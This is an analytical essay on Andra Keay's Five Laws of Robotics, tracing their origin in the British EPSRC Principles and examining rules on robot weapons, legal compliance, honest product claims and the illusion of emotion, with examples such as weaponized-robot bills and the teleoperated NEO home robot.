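# Andra Keay's Five Laws of Robotics and the Good Robot Design Council

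## Where the five laws came from and whom they address

The Five Laws of Robotics are design guidelines that the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics published in November 2016. Andra Keay, who runs the association, has since presented them in talks and articles and calls them her own. They have no legal force. Keay knowingly took the word "laws" from the novelist Isaac Asimov, but her laws are distinct from the three he invented for the robots in his stories. Most of the content of Keay's laws comes from the EPSRC Principles of Robotics, five rules that a group of British experts drafted in 2010 for people who design, sell and use robots.

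In plain words, the 2016 list runs as follows:

- Nobody should design a robot as a weapon.
- Robots should comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
- A robot is a product, so it should be safe and reliable, and its makers should not overstate what it can do.
- A robot is a manufactured object. Nobody should use the illusion of emotions and agency, meaning the impression that it has feelings or purposes of its own, to exploit vulnerable people.
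- Anyone should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot.

The five laws first appeared in Robohub's *What is good robot design?* (2016), a post on a robotics news site. In the same post, Silicon Valley Robotics announced a Good Robot Design Council to accompany them. The association is a non-profit that supports the development and sale of robots, so the laws come from within the industry and have no regulator behind them. Its home region, the San Francisco Bay Area, has many potential readers. Silicon Valley Robotics' *Response to NIST RFI 2019-08818*, a letter to the US standards agency, puts the number there at more than 600 robotics companies and 50 research laboratories. Keay came to the industry from cultural theory. O'Reilly's *Andra Keay*, a short biography, lists a master's degree in human-robot culture from the University of Sydney in 2011, and earlier work as a robot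 hobbyist, science educator and film-maker.

### The British principles

In September 2010, the UK research councils for engineering and physical sciences (the EPSRC) and for the arts and humanities held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, law, the social sciences and the arts. The participants' rules went online in 2011. The print version, *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), gives each rule in both "semi-legal" wording and looser wording for a general audience. For example, the semi-legal rule on responsibility is "The person with legal responsibility for a robot should be attributed", and the general version is "It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot". Each rule has a commentary, and seven messages to roboticists about their own conduct follow the rules. One is a commitment to contact journalists who get the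 facts wrong.

The group described the rules as a "living document" to inform debate and said expressly that they were not hard-and-fast laws. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part, has written the fullest account of the motives. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), she recalled that the organisers had not asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time, and the whole group spent much of the final day writing. According to Bryson, the meeting was held because the research council, or somebody above it, feared that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The organisers told the participants that this would be a severe threat to the economy. The printed text partly supports her account, since one of the seven messages warns roboticists against ending up like GM scientists, whose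 statements to the press had no effect.

The document had aims beyond reassurance. Bryson credits the participants, not the council, with two ideas that now seem central to it: that a robot is never legally responsible, and that users should not be deceived about what a robot can do. The academics had all seen people get confused about what robots are, and they worried that a company or government could exploit this confusion by shifting blame onto a robot.

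People disagreed about whether the Principles, a living document, should change. Bryson thinks policy should be hard to alter so that it can act as a rudder. In April 2016 the UK's society for artificial intelligence research held a workshop to re-examine the Principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical Principles of Robotics* that the participants voted on fourteen amendments, additions or reflections and adopted nine. They argued heatedly over whether a robot could ever be more than a machine or tool, but agreed unanimously that the Principles needed amending through "a thorough and inclusive process". The rules nevertheless went into print the next year with only minor corrections of grammar and consistency. Keay's association adapted the unrevised rules in November 2016, seven months after the workshop's specialists had voted to revise them.

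Silicon Valley Robotics credited the EPSRC, and its list closely follows the general-audience version of the EPSRC's rules. The rule on responsibility is identical. The edits to the other rules are small. The list omits an exception for national security, adds reliability and honest description to the rule on products, and replaces "intent" with "agency".

One small edit affects whom the rules address. In the British wording, robots should be "designed and operated to comply" with the law, which implies a designer and an operator, whereas in Keay's they simply "should comply". The semi-legal version of the same rule opens with "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", a sentence missing from both the British general-audience version and the 2016 list. Silicon Valley Robotics based its list on the plainer general-audience text and so left out the clearest statement of what the academics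 cared about most.

Keay has restated the laws at least twice under shorter headings, in Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020) and *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023).

### Why design

Keay's case for design rules starts from the idea that robots are only beginning to change society, so people can still influence how they do it. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, *Andra Keay on robots crossing the chasm*, she described robots leaving the closed-off cells of factories for airports, shopping malls and hospitals. She compared this to the spread of the car, which took about thirty years to reshape cities and altered jobs, culture and law along the way.

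Keay had been following groups that work on the ethics, law and standards of robotics, and thought them valuable but "often acting after the fact". Designers can act earlier, because they decide what a robot records and whether it has a face before a regulator or an ethicist sees it.

Keay argued that designers do not need to invent a morality, because existing law already marks out much of what society accepts. A designer who follows the guidelines will build something that fits what society accepts. Without them, she said, people do things simply because the technology is new and no rule forbids it yet. She gave 3D-printed weapons and the uneducated use of drones as examples. This is the reasoning behind the claim in the 2016 announcement that design guidelines can "fill the ethical gap in between standards and laws".

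It is not obvious what is in that gap if existing law already defines what is acceptable. Bryson argues roughly this about the British rules, saying that responsibility for a robot is no different from responsibility for any other manufactured object, so the laws of the land should be adequate. Boden and colleagues point out that designers are not lawyers and need reminding that a robot which does its task as well as possible may conflict with somebody's rights. On that reading, the gap exists mostly because designers are not thinking about the existing rules, so the two positions are closer than they look.

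The contrast with standards is also less sharp than Keay makes it. In April 2016, seven months ahead of Keay, a British standards body published BS 8611, a standard on the ethical design of robots that incorporates the EPSRC Principles. It lists deception and anthropomorphism (treating a machine as if it were human) among the hazards of robots.

A bigger difficulty is that a guideline works ahead of time only if designers read it and act on it. Keay (2020) made this point about other people's documents in *AI Ethics*, an essay for the chip designer Arm, arguing that principles do not matter unless they come with calls to action and some way of holding people to account. The 2016 list alone would fail that test. Keay's 2020 and 2023 articles partly meet it, since both add five practical proposals, including design awards and a registry of robots.

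### Rules for makers and rules for machines

Asimov's laws bind the robot. It may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that duty, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws. Asimov later added a higher law against harming humanity as a whole. In his fiction the laws are built into the robots, and much of the plot comes from the ways the laws go wrong.

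Boden and colleagues give several reasons for not using Asimov's laws. A robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm. It cannot understand every order, when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean. Asimov's own stories are full of loopholes. The objection they call most important is that the laws treat robots "as if they were people", while in real life the subjects of any law must be the humans who design and use robots. They therefore called their own list rules for robotics, "not robots".

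According to Bryson, the first three British rules correct Asimov's three laws in order. Asimov's first law forbids robots to injure people. The group instead told people not to design robots for killing, because a robot is not a responsible party and so cannot kill in the relevant sense. In the second rule, obedience to orders becomes compliance with ordinary law. The third replaces self-preservation with product safety, because a robot has no self to protect, and the duty is now to protect people from badly made machines.

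Tom Sorell, a philosopher and another author of the Principles, also raises an ethical objection. In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to*, he accepts that Asimov's laws would suit a care robot whose main goal was to keep an elderly person safe, but he holds that people need the freedom to harm themselves. A robot that could never let someone come to harm would have to override an old man who insisted on taking the stairs.

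Keay also rejects Asimov, for a somewhat different reason. In 2023 she wrote that Asimov, like many others in the era of symbolic AI (the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit rules), believed effective behavioural rules could be defined for all robots everywhere, and that she did not. In her essay for Arm, she explained that real ethical problems depend on context, including who is affected and who made the decision, and that the right action will vary with local culture and consumer law. In the same essay she endorsed the British approach as one "intended for the roboticists, not the robots".

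If engineers built a machine that could reliably apply a general rule against harm in any setting, Keay's 2023 objection would lose most of its force, but the British one would not, because people would still make and own the machine.

This makes the 2023 headings surprising. The first two are "Robots should not kill" and "Robots should obey the law". The robot is the subject of both, as in Asimov's laws, and the verbs are the ones the British group had worked to remove. Bryson singles out "obeying" as a notion that already implies moral agency.

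Keay anticipated some of this criticism. She opened the 2023 article by saying that she was not suggesting actual laws, that Asimov had not been either, and that she used the name because Asimov is so hard to avoid in the public's idea of what needs doing. This, together with her disbelief in global behavioural rules, answers the charge that she wants to program five laws into a machine. It does not explain why the laws are worded as duties of robots. The text under the headings does better, saying that people should not be able to weaponize robots and that robots "should be built" to comply. But the explanation under the heading about truthfulness still says that the robot should not lie.

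Keay's 2020 wording had been more careful. The heading was "Robots should (be designed to) obey the law", and underneath it she restored the semi-legal sentence about humans being the responsible agents. The bracketed words made the rule address designers again. By 2023 both the bracketed words and the sentence had gone, and the article does not explain why.

This difference in wording matters because people don't always read the explanations, and the short headings are what end up on slides. If a delivery robot knocks someone over and the rule people remember is that robots should obey the law, it is natural to think the robot has failed. Bryson's stated worry was that the public might come to believe a badly made or badly operated robot "is itself to blame". Unlike the 2020 wording, the 2023 headings alone do not guard against that belief.

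Even on a generous reading, Keay's laws address fewer people than the British ones. Boden and colleagues assign duties to owners and users as well as to designers and manufacturers. For instance, a parent who buys a robot for a child may have to supervise the play. Keay focuses on those who build robots. *Making good robots* (Keay, 2017), the notice for a conference talk, gives her view that robot builders should take responsibility for considering all the social consequences of releasing their technology. This focus follows from her argument about timing, but it provides less guidance on the careless use of a well-made robot.

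### The Good Robot Design Council

In 2016, the Good Robot Design Council was apparently meant to bring the guidelines to designers. According to the announcement of 8 November 2016, Silicon Valley Robotics "has launched" the Council. But the association's own page, *Good Robot Design Council & Guidelines*, says that it invited design experts to create the Council in 2016 and that the formal launch would come in early 2017. The association also promised there, evidently in a later edit, to announce in 2019 how to get involved, and included a link for prospective partners.

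A search for the Council's members found only those two pages naming it, and neither names a member, a meeting or a publication. The Council is also missing from documents where one would expect it. The association's 2019 letter to the standards agency lists seventeen concerns about robots and mentions the association's part in an ethics initiative of the engineers' body IEEE, but not a design council of its own. Keay's 2020 and 2023 articles on the five laws and how to put them into practice don't mention the Council either.

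The Council probably never became a working body, and the laws probably survived because Keay kept giving talks about them. Two promised dates passed without any visible announcement, and by 2020 Silicon Valley Robotics was using industry awards to encourage responsible design. The Council may have met anyway, since an informal group of advisers could easily leave no trace online.

She still runs the association. SNF Nostos' *Andra Keay*, a participant page for a 2026 event, gives her title as managing director, and IEEE ICRA's *Latest Past Events* lists her on a 2026 conference panel about the financial return on humanoid robots. Dated statements by her on robot ethics from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The closest is Keay's *Speaker*, an undated list of the talks she offers, which includes one on ethical robot design and another titled "The Real Laws of Robotics". The description of the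 second talk begins "Forget Asimov" and lists product liability, user expectations, venture capital timelines and infrastructure constraints as the forces that govern real robots. These "laws" are pressures that a robot's maker works under, rather than commands to the robot or advice to the maker.

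## No weapons and compliance with the law

Keay has published three versions of her first law, which is against robot weapons, and they differ mainly over exceptions. Under the general-audience version of the EPSRC rule, people should not design robots as weapons "except for national security reasons". Keay's 2016 list, in Robohub, dropped the exception, so read literally it rules out military robots too. Her 2020 version, also in Robohub, used the heading "There should be no killer robots" but restored the EPSRC exception. In the same article, she referred readers to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that opposes lethal autonomous weapons, even though the exception would let governments build them. In her 2023 Robohub version, headed "Robots should not kill", she wrote that a ban on weaponizing robots might have "lawful exclusions" for defence forces or first responders.

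Keay does not explain these changes. The missing exception in 2016 may not have been a considered position on armies. In her interview with O'Reilly she called the rule "very high-level" and the first one people would think of, which sounds more like a broad principle than a finished policy. By 2023 she was describing a disagreement, without taking a side, between people who oppose lethal autonomous weapons in any form and people who accept them if a human is in command and someone can be held legally accountable.

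### What counts as a robot weapon

The wordings treat three cases differently: a robot that a company builds as a weapon, a general-purpose robot that somebody buys and mounts a gun on, and an unarmed robot that somebody deliberately drives into another person.

| Wording | Robot built as a weapon | General-purpose robot armed later | Unarmed robot used as a blunt instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC, 2011 | Forbidden, except for national security | Unclear | Not covered |
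| Keay, 2016 | Forbidden | Unclear | Not covered |
| Keay, 2020 | Forbidden, except for national security | Unclear | Not covered |
| Keay, 2023 | Forbidden, with possible exclusions for defence forces and first responders | Forbidden, with the same possible exclusions | Covered by the heading only |

The older wordings are rules about design, so it is unclear how they apply to a robot that is armed after it is made. A person who bolts a rifle onto a robot dog has arguably designed a new machine whose main purpose is to be a weapon, and the rule would then apply to that person. The company that made the robot dog has broken no rule, even if it put a mounting rail on the back. Keay's 2023 wording removes the doubt because it covers people weaponizing robots at any stage.

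Boden and colleagues deliberately left improvised weapons out of their rule. In their commentary, they concede that a creative user could probably turn any robot to violence, and they compare robots to knives, which can spread butter or stab people. This seems right for a design rule, because no designer could prevent every such use. They also accept that farmers need guns to kill vermin. The semi-legal British rule concerns harm to humans, so it would allow a farm robot that shot rats. Keay's 2016 rule might well forbid the same robot, because it covers weapons of any kind.

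The British group deleted a phrase that would have let makers or owners build "self defence" into a robot, such as a taser that shocks anyone trying to steal it. The group acknowledged that this was stricter than existing law, under which the question would be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault.

### The exception for national security

According to Bryson, a simple ban on robots as tools for killing would have satisfied the pacifist wishes of most people at the 2010 retreat. But armies were already using robots as weapons, and the group came to accept that opening with a principle "known to be false" would make the document less influential. Bryson adds that practical policy must consider a government's security and industrial needs, and that in 2014 the UK was the world's sixth largest arms dealer.

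The obvious objection is that the exception defeats the rule, because it exempts armed forces, which have the most money and the most reason to build robot weapons. The rule also does not define national security or specify who may invoke it, so a government could try to use the exception for border patrols or riot control. Bryson grants that the first principle might seem "neutralised", but thinks it still makes an important social point, that robots are not to be weapons in civil society.

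Bryson's reply is fairly convincing, because people outside armies do arm robots, and several legislatures have since tried to stop them. Her reasoning also counts against Keay's 2016 wording, because a rule against all robot weapons misdescribed the world in 2016, as it had in 2010. Keay had restored the exception by 2020.

### Armed police robots

Keay's 2016 rule forbids anyone to design a robot for police to send into a building to shoot a barricaded gunman. Her 2023 text could permit such a robot, since police officers are first responders and the exclusion for first responders requires only that the use be lawful.

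Bryson reads the British rule as forbidding police from using lethal robots. In a note she added to her account in March 2023, she explained that the group wanted to allow such robots only in war. She argued that police may kill only in self-defence, and that robots "have no selves to defend".

As stated, this argument overlooks that in many countries the police may also use deadly force to protect other people. An officer who fires through a robot might be saving a hostage. A better argument, close to Bryson's, is that an officer who operates a robot from the street is not in danger, so a common justification for shooting no longer applies, and the officer can often wait. That would make lethal police robots hard to justify in most cases, though not in all.

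Keay's text does not settle the matter, because it leaves the decision to the law. Lawmakers in the United States are still debating the question.

### Bills and pledges

Keay's 2023 article mentions a Californian proposal to fine people who build or modify weaponized robots, but does not name it. The date and description fit a bill called AB 79. Plural Policy's *AB 79* (2022), which tracks the bill, lists fines of $1,000 to $5,000 for knowingly making, modifying, selling or operating an armed robot or drone. CalMatters' *AB 79* (2023) dates the bill's failure to 23 May 2023, twelve days after Keay's article came out. The Assembly's public safety committee never gave it a hearing.

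Its successor, AB 2681, did much better. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2681* (2024) lists Boston Dynamics, the maker of the robot dog Spot, as the bill's sponsor and Keay's association, Silicon Valley Robotics, as a supporter. Keay says her five laws are not proposals for actual laws, but her association backed a statute with much the same content as the first one.

Both chambers approved AB 2681 unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) reports that Newsom thought the bill would limit useful police work with robots and restrict the force that police could use through them. Yet according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the bill had an exemption for police that let officials use an armed robot to dispose of explosives or to meet an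 imminent, deadly threat to human life. If that exemption survived into the final text, Newsom wanted to leave the police more freedom than they would need to deal with the barricaded gunman. A third attempt, SB 93, failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB93* (2025).

Wessling (2025) reports in *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* that six robot makers promised in a 2022 open letter not to arm their own machines. The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Unitree, ANYbotics, Agility Robotics, Open Robotics and Clearpath Robotics. The letter also called on policymakers and the rest of the industry to help stop people arming general-purpose robots. The companies needed that help because their pledge did not bind their customers. Kelly Peterson, a lawyer for Boston Dynamics, told Massachusetts legislators in July 2025 that people were mounting machine guns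 on robot dogs and selling robots with flamethrowers.

Peterson was testifying for a Massachusetts Senate bill. The House version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), has since moved further. The bill would make it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, possess or operate a robot with a weapon on it. A first offender would serve at least 18 months, a far harsher penalty than California's fines. The US military and the state's National Guard are exempt, as are defence companies working under contract. The bill would also forbid using any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime or to harass or physically restrain a person, so it covers some cases that design rules miss.

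The Massachusetts text is closer to Bryson than to Newsom on police robots. Apart from explosives, testing and training, it allows police to use an armed robot only "for the destruction of property" when somebody's life or safety is in imminent danger, so they could use one to blow open a gunman's door but not to shoot him. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) summarises the exemption more broadly, as letting police use weaponized robots for bomb disposal or imminent threats.

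The bill is not yet law. The House passed it by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, and it went to the Senate's Ways and Means committee the next day. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it there at the end of August. The normal formal session had ended on 31 July. Healy (2026), in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, explains that new rules let lawmakers meet formally after that date for bills that have reached a conference committee, where the two chambers settle their differences. A bill that the Senate has not passed does not qualify by itself. Mintz had pointed out that lawmakers could instead fold it into a larger economic development bill.

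### The Geneva decision

These bills leave armies out, as the British rule did. The international talks on autonomous weapons do deal with armies, but they have moved slowly. On 21 November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty, agreed in Geneva to work on possible rules for two more years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they promised to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

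The British group exempted armies because a rule that included them would not have been credible. Sixteen years later, that judgement still looks realistic. The talks concern weapons that can find and engage targets with some autonomy, so even a binding agreement would probably not cover the police robot in the example, which an officer could steer and fire by remote control. The Massachusetts bill, however, covers both remote-controlled and autonomous machines.

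### Designing a robot to comply with the law

The second law has changed less. Under the semi-legal British rule, robots should comply "as far as is practicable" with existing laws and with fundamental rights and freedoms, including privacy. Keay's 2016 list dropped "as far as is practicable" and the mention of fundamental rights and freedoms, keeping only existing law, "including privacy". She restored both phrases in 2020 and left them out again in 2023, when she asked for compliance with "existing laws, including privacy laws".

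The phrase about rights matters because a robot that films a whole household might break no statute in some places and still be a serious intrusion. The British wording gives the robot's designer a reason to reconsider, which the 2023 wording does not clearly do.

Boden and colleagues explain what compliance involves through the example of a robot that cares for a vulnerable person. The robot may be useful for collecting information about the patient around the clock and sending it to a hospital. The designer has to weigh this benefit against the patient's right to privacy and to control their own life, which includes refusing treatment. The commentary adds that the data should be kept only for a limited time, and suggests an off-switch.

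Most of this has to happen before the robot goes on sale. If its main job is to detect falls, cameras in every room might work best, but a simpler sensor that cannot recognise faces might be good enough. The robot could send the hospital continuous video, or only an alert when something goes wrong. These choices determine how much private information exists, and a privacy policy written afterwards cannot undo them.

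A patient who turns the robot off and then falls will get no help from it. Boden and colleagues compare using the off-switch to refusing treatment, which implies that a competent adult may take that risk. It is less clear who should control the switch when the patient has dementia, and the commentary does not address this.

Bryson also points out that a home robot shares its space with everyone in the house and can pick up conversations, written material and the family's daily schedule. People may come to treat it like a pet or a trusted relative and forget that it can pass on what it records. Private information might then end up in a public cloud, or in a supposedly private one that somebody hacks. Giving the patient an off-switch does little to protect a visiting nurse or grandchild who does not know the robot is recording.

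### When the law gives little guidance

The main objection to the second law is that it helps only where existing law is adequate. Sometimes no law covers the issue. California's legislators tried three times to ban armed robots because they thought existing law did not do enough, but all three bills failed, so a designer in California who asks only what is legal will get less guidance from the second law than from the first. Sometimes the law is out of date because legislators wrote it before anyone had a moving, networked camera at home. A robot sold in twenty countries also has to meet twenty sets of rules, which may conflict.

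In her essay for Arm, Keay called "uncertain jurisdiction" one of the biggest challenges for an ethical approach to new technology, and in 2023 she admitted that compliance across jurisdictions is technically very complex. A company could build to the strictest rules it faces, but this does not work when one country requires it to keep a record that another requires it to delete.

The law may also be bad. If a government required care robots to share their recordings with the police, a designer who followed Keay's 2023 wording would comply. The British wording would at least alert the designer to a conflict with fundamental rights, although it would not resolve it.

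Keay's main answer is that existing law already records much of what society accepts, which is also the premise behind her case for design rules. The Massachusetts bill partly supports her. It would require police to get a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property wherever an officer would need one to enter. Legislators could extend a norm that people had long accepted rather than invent a new one for robots.

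The same clause also shows the limits of such borrowing. It covers only robots that carry a weapon or "disrupter technology", the sort of equipment that bomb squads use, so arguments about an unarmed camera drone must still rely on older law on searches. As a warrant rule for police, it also deals with outsiders entering a home, whereas a care robot is already there because the patient or the family invited it. The clause does not address the hard questions about a care robot, which are what it may record, who may see the recordings, and how long to keep a video of the patient's bedroom.

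Her other answer, written in 2023, is that successful companies will comply early because otherwise there will be many court cases and insurance claims, which would damage the reputation of all robotics companies. This is plausible for injuries. If a robot breaks somebody's leg, the victim knows about it and may sue, so the maker's insurer has a reason to care about the design.

Keay's argument is weaker for privacy. A patient whose care robot sends too much data to too many people may never find out, and a patient who doesn't know about the harm cannot sue. If no law covers the harm, there may be no case to bring. Some of the damage to reputation also falls on other companies rather than on the careless firm. The argument therefore better explains why an industry association would want its members to comply than why each member would comply.

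## Honest products and the illusion of emotion

Keay's third law is about what people believe a robot can do, and her fourth is about what they believe it feels or wants. Both differ a good deal from the British originals.

| Version | Law three | Law four |
|---|---|---|
| EPSRC, semi-legal | Design processes should assure safety and security | No deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users; the robot's machine nature should be transparent |
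| EPSRC, general audience | Robots should be safe and secure | Nobody should exploit vulnerable users through an illusion of emotions and intent |
| Keay, 2016 | Robots should be safe and reliable and not misrepresent their capabilities | Nobody should exploit vulnerable users through an illusion of emotions and agency |
| Keay, 2020 | As in the semi-legal EPSRC rule | As in the semi-legal EPSRC rule, but for all users |
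| Keay, 2023 | Robots should be safe and reliable, and do what they claim in the way they claim | Robots should not lie |

### Security, reliability and honesty

The 2016 version of law three leaves out security. Boden and colleagues had included it partly because the public knows outsiders can hack computers, and they wanted the industry to adopt tests that would reassure people before any robot went on sale. Keay restored security in 2020, when she returned to the semi-legal text. In her essay for Arm that year, she also asked how anyone could be sure a robot had not been "hacked or hijacked". The 2023 version omits security again.

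Security needs different tests from safety, even though it is arguably part of safety, since a hijacked robot is dangerous. A safety engineer asks what happens if a motor fails or a child gets in the way, while a security engineer assumes that somebody is trying to make the robot misbehave. A designer working only from the 2016 or 2023 text could easily forget the security tests.

Keay added reliability without specifying how much is enough. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks, whose companies have sold robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, estimates that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. Even then, a home robot that did twenty chores a day would fail about once every seven weeks.

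Keay's other addition was a rule requiring honesty about a robot's capabilities. In the O'Reilly interview she called it "very significant" and said many companies were stretching their claims "way too much". The clearest violation is a false statement, such as an advertisement saying a robot can fold laundry when it cannot.

A staged demonstration is harder to judge, because everything the audience sees may really have happened. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes robot shows in which the organisers kept the human operators behind the stage, so that the robots seemed to act alone. At a robot race, four engineers accompanied one humanoid around an obstacle course, two holding a frame to catch it if it fell and two steering. Brooks warns that videos have similar problems, since a company may have sped up the film, used a remote operator or needed many takes.

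Keay's 2023 wording deals with hidden operators better than her 2016 wording. If a hidden operator makes a robot fold a shirt, the company can argue that the robot is physically capable of folding shirts, but not as easily that it works "in the manner" claimed. Many companies, however, make no explicit claim. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small website's check of ten videos from six robot makers, found that in five the makers did not state whether the robot was acting by itself. In three others, all from Figure, the company said that it was. One was partly labelled, and the site could not check the last.

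A robot's appearance can also mislead people, even when nobody makes a claim about the robot. Brooks's first law is that a robot's appearance leads people to expect a certain level of ability and intelligence, and that the robot must meet or slightly exceed those expectations. A Roomba is a flat disk, so nobody expects it to climb stairs or clean windows. People expect much more from a machine with a head, arms and five-fingered hands.

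Keay's laws do not mention appearance, but the 2016 announcement in Robohub did. It cited the industrial designer Dieter Rams on leaving out unnecessary features, and added that "humanoids are not always the best robots". This would be hard to turn into a rule, because a human shape has honest uses, such as reaching shelves built for people. Brooks argues on commercial grounds that a glamorous robot may attract investors, but disappointed customers will not buy another one.

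### The case of NEO

NEO, a humanoid home robot from 1X, is a good test of law three. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000. According to The Robot Report, the company promised that NEO would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day, and that owners could schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely through any chore it did not know. The company's website said that NEO was autonomous by default.

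DroneXL (2025), in a less flattering account of the launch, reported that NEO could not yet fold laundry or load a dishwasher on its own, and that every task needed a remote operator who watched the home through the robot's cameras. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had been open about this with the *Wall Street Journal*.

The company later made stronger claims. In a press release about a new AI model for NEO, a 1X researcher said the model could turn any prompt into "a fully autonomous robot action", even with unfamiliar objects. Independent reports were more cautious. In July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, praised NEO's hands, which have touch sensors and force control, but wrote that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры,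 но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that NEO was on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

1X did not hide its operators from buyers, so calling NEO a fraud would be unfair. But "autonomous by default" is much harder to defend if the robot needs a person for nearly all the chores people would buy it for. The press release is also doubtful under the 2023 wording, because even if the model can attempt any request, customers will hear a promise that it succeeds. The launch video is also a problem, because far more people saw it than will ever read the terms of sale. According to Token Runner, 1X's post of the video on X had more than 69 million impressions, and 1X did not say in the post's text whether NEO was acting by itself.

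### Safe at which task?

Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argues that a robot that is secure, reliable and honestly described may still not be safe, because safety depends on the robot's task, which can be hard to define when the robot is part of a larger system. Boddington, a philosopher, was criticising the British rule, but the argument applies equally to Keay's.

Her main example is a robot that helps elderly hospital patients to drink. Dehydration is common on wards and can cause confusion, so the robot would meet a real need. Even if it never spills, scalds anybody or gives a patient too much, patients who drink more may wet the bed more often. Staff may then fit catheters, and some patients may become incontinent in hospital and never recover. They might then need specialist accommodation and occupy a hospital bed while they wait for it. Other patients may fall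 on their way to the toilet.

The robot in this example complies with every version of law three. It is safe if its task is to give people water, but it may not be if its task is to help care for elderly patients. In that case, the better it is at giving them water, the more trouble it may cause. Boddington adds that part of the existing task may go unnoticed. A healthcare assistant who brings a drink might also chat with the patient or notice that something is wrong, and the hospital's managers may not know how much this matters.

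A manufacturer could reply that the hospital decides how many staff are available to take patients to the toilet. Boddington accepts that responsibility may lie with the designers, the users or both, depending on the case. She suggests that roboticists test their machines where people will use them and discuss the results with those people. That seems right for a hospital robot, since a short trial on a ward could reveal the extra trips to the toilet. It is less helpful for a general-purpose home robot like NEO, which has no single task to test.

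### Expressing, deceiving and exploiting

The fourth law involves three things that are easily confused: expressing an emotion, deceiving someone and exploiting them. A toy robot that droops when its battery runs low expresses something like tiredness, and its owner may understand that it just needs charging. A robot that tells a lonely man it missed him may deceive him, even if nobody gains from it. If the robot then says it will be sad unless he buys an upgrade, its maker is exploiting him. Boden and colleagues worried about this last case. They thought robot toys could give comfort and a form of companionship, but that a manufacturer might claim a toy had needs or desires that cost the family money.

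The semi-legal version of the British rule bans deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable people and requires that a robot's machine nature be transparent. A robot may give an impression of intelligence, as long as anyone who deals with it can "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is. Keay's 2016 list omits the transparency requirement because she based it on the general-audience version, which also omits it. Under the 2016 wording, a robot may say it missed its owner unless somebody uses the illusion to exploit the owner.

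In 2020 Keay restored transparency and removed the word "vulnerable". By 2023 the rule was that robots should be truthful, whether or not they exploited anyone. This version is simpler, and it rightly protects everyone, since healthy adults can also be lonely or distracted. But read literally, it is too broad, because it forbids a robot in a children's play from claiming to be a pirate. It is also too narrow. A whimper is not a statement, so the rule does not clearly forbid a robot from whimpering when its owner tries to cancel a subscription.

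Keay's explanation in Robohub covers misleading impressions as well as false statements. Her first example is a robot or avatar that claims to be your friend. An adult may take this as a figure of speech, but a small child may believe it and tell the robot secrets. Her second example is a robot that speaks in a human voice as if a real person were listening. It may say nothing false, and a short announcement at the start could correct the impression.

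Her last example is a robot that does not explain that other people may be listening, perhaps remotely or later. This deception is an omission and has little to do with emotion. It also shows a gap in the British rule, which protects people who mistake a machine for something more. A visitor to a house with a remotely operated NEO could make the opposite mistake and undress in front of what seems to be an appliance while a stranger watches through its cameras. Telling the visitor that NEO is a machine would not help. Keay's 2023 version covers this case better than any earlier version.

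### When people know it is a machine

Transparency protects people only if knowing the truth changes how they react. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, doubts that it always does. Prescott, a psychologist and a director of a company that develops companion robots, separates what robots are from how people see them. This gives four combinations, each with its own ethical problems.

| | People see robots as just tools | People see robots as having minds of some kind |
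|---|---|---|
| **Robots are just tools** | Designers might mislead people about what a robot is | People may value their relationships with robots, or think that robots can suffer, even when their machine nature is plain |
| **Robots have some significant psychological capacities** | People might mistreat robots that can suffer, without realising it | People will have to live alongside a new kind of being |

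According to Prescott, the EPSRC Principles address only the top left box. He thinks the bottom row is possible in theory but does not claim that such robots exist yet. Bryson answers this sort of objection by saying that a robot will always be something people made. If AI did change what it means to be a machine, she argues, a designer could comply with the rule by telling people about the machine's new nature.

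The top right box is the more immediate problem for Keay's law. Prescott cites a 1944 study in which Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of simple moving geometric shapes. Viewers saw characters with motives, though nobody could have mistaken the shapes for people. Some Japanese owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo mourned when their robots stopped working. Prescott compares this to watching a film, which can move people who know it isn't real.

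This is a strong objection to relying on transparency, because a company can tell customers that its robot has no feelings and still make money from their attachment to it. It is weaker against the 2016 wording, which concerns how people use the illusion. Some optical illusions persist after you learn how they work, and the illusion of emotion may be similar.

Some roboticists object to the rule because they think certain therapeutic robots need deception to work, for example to make people feel less lonely and so less depressed. Bryson answers that this claim can be tested. There would be a trade-off to debate only if experiments showed that a robot cannot engage people emotionally without deceiving them. She thinks this is unlikely, since people get attached to fictional characters and to objects that plainly have no minds.

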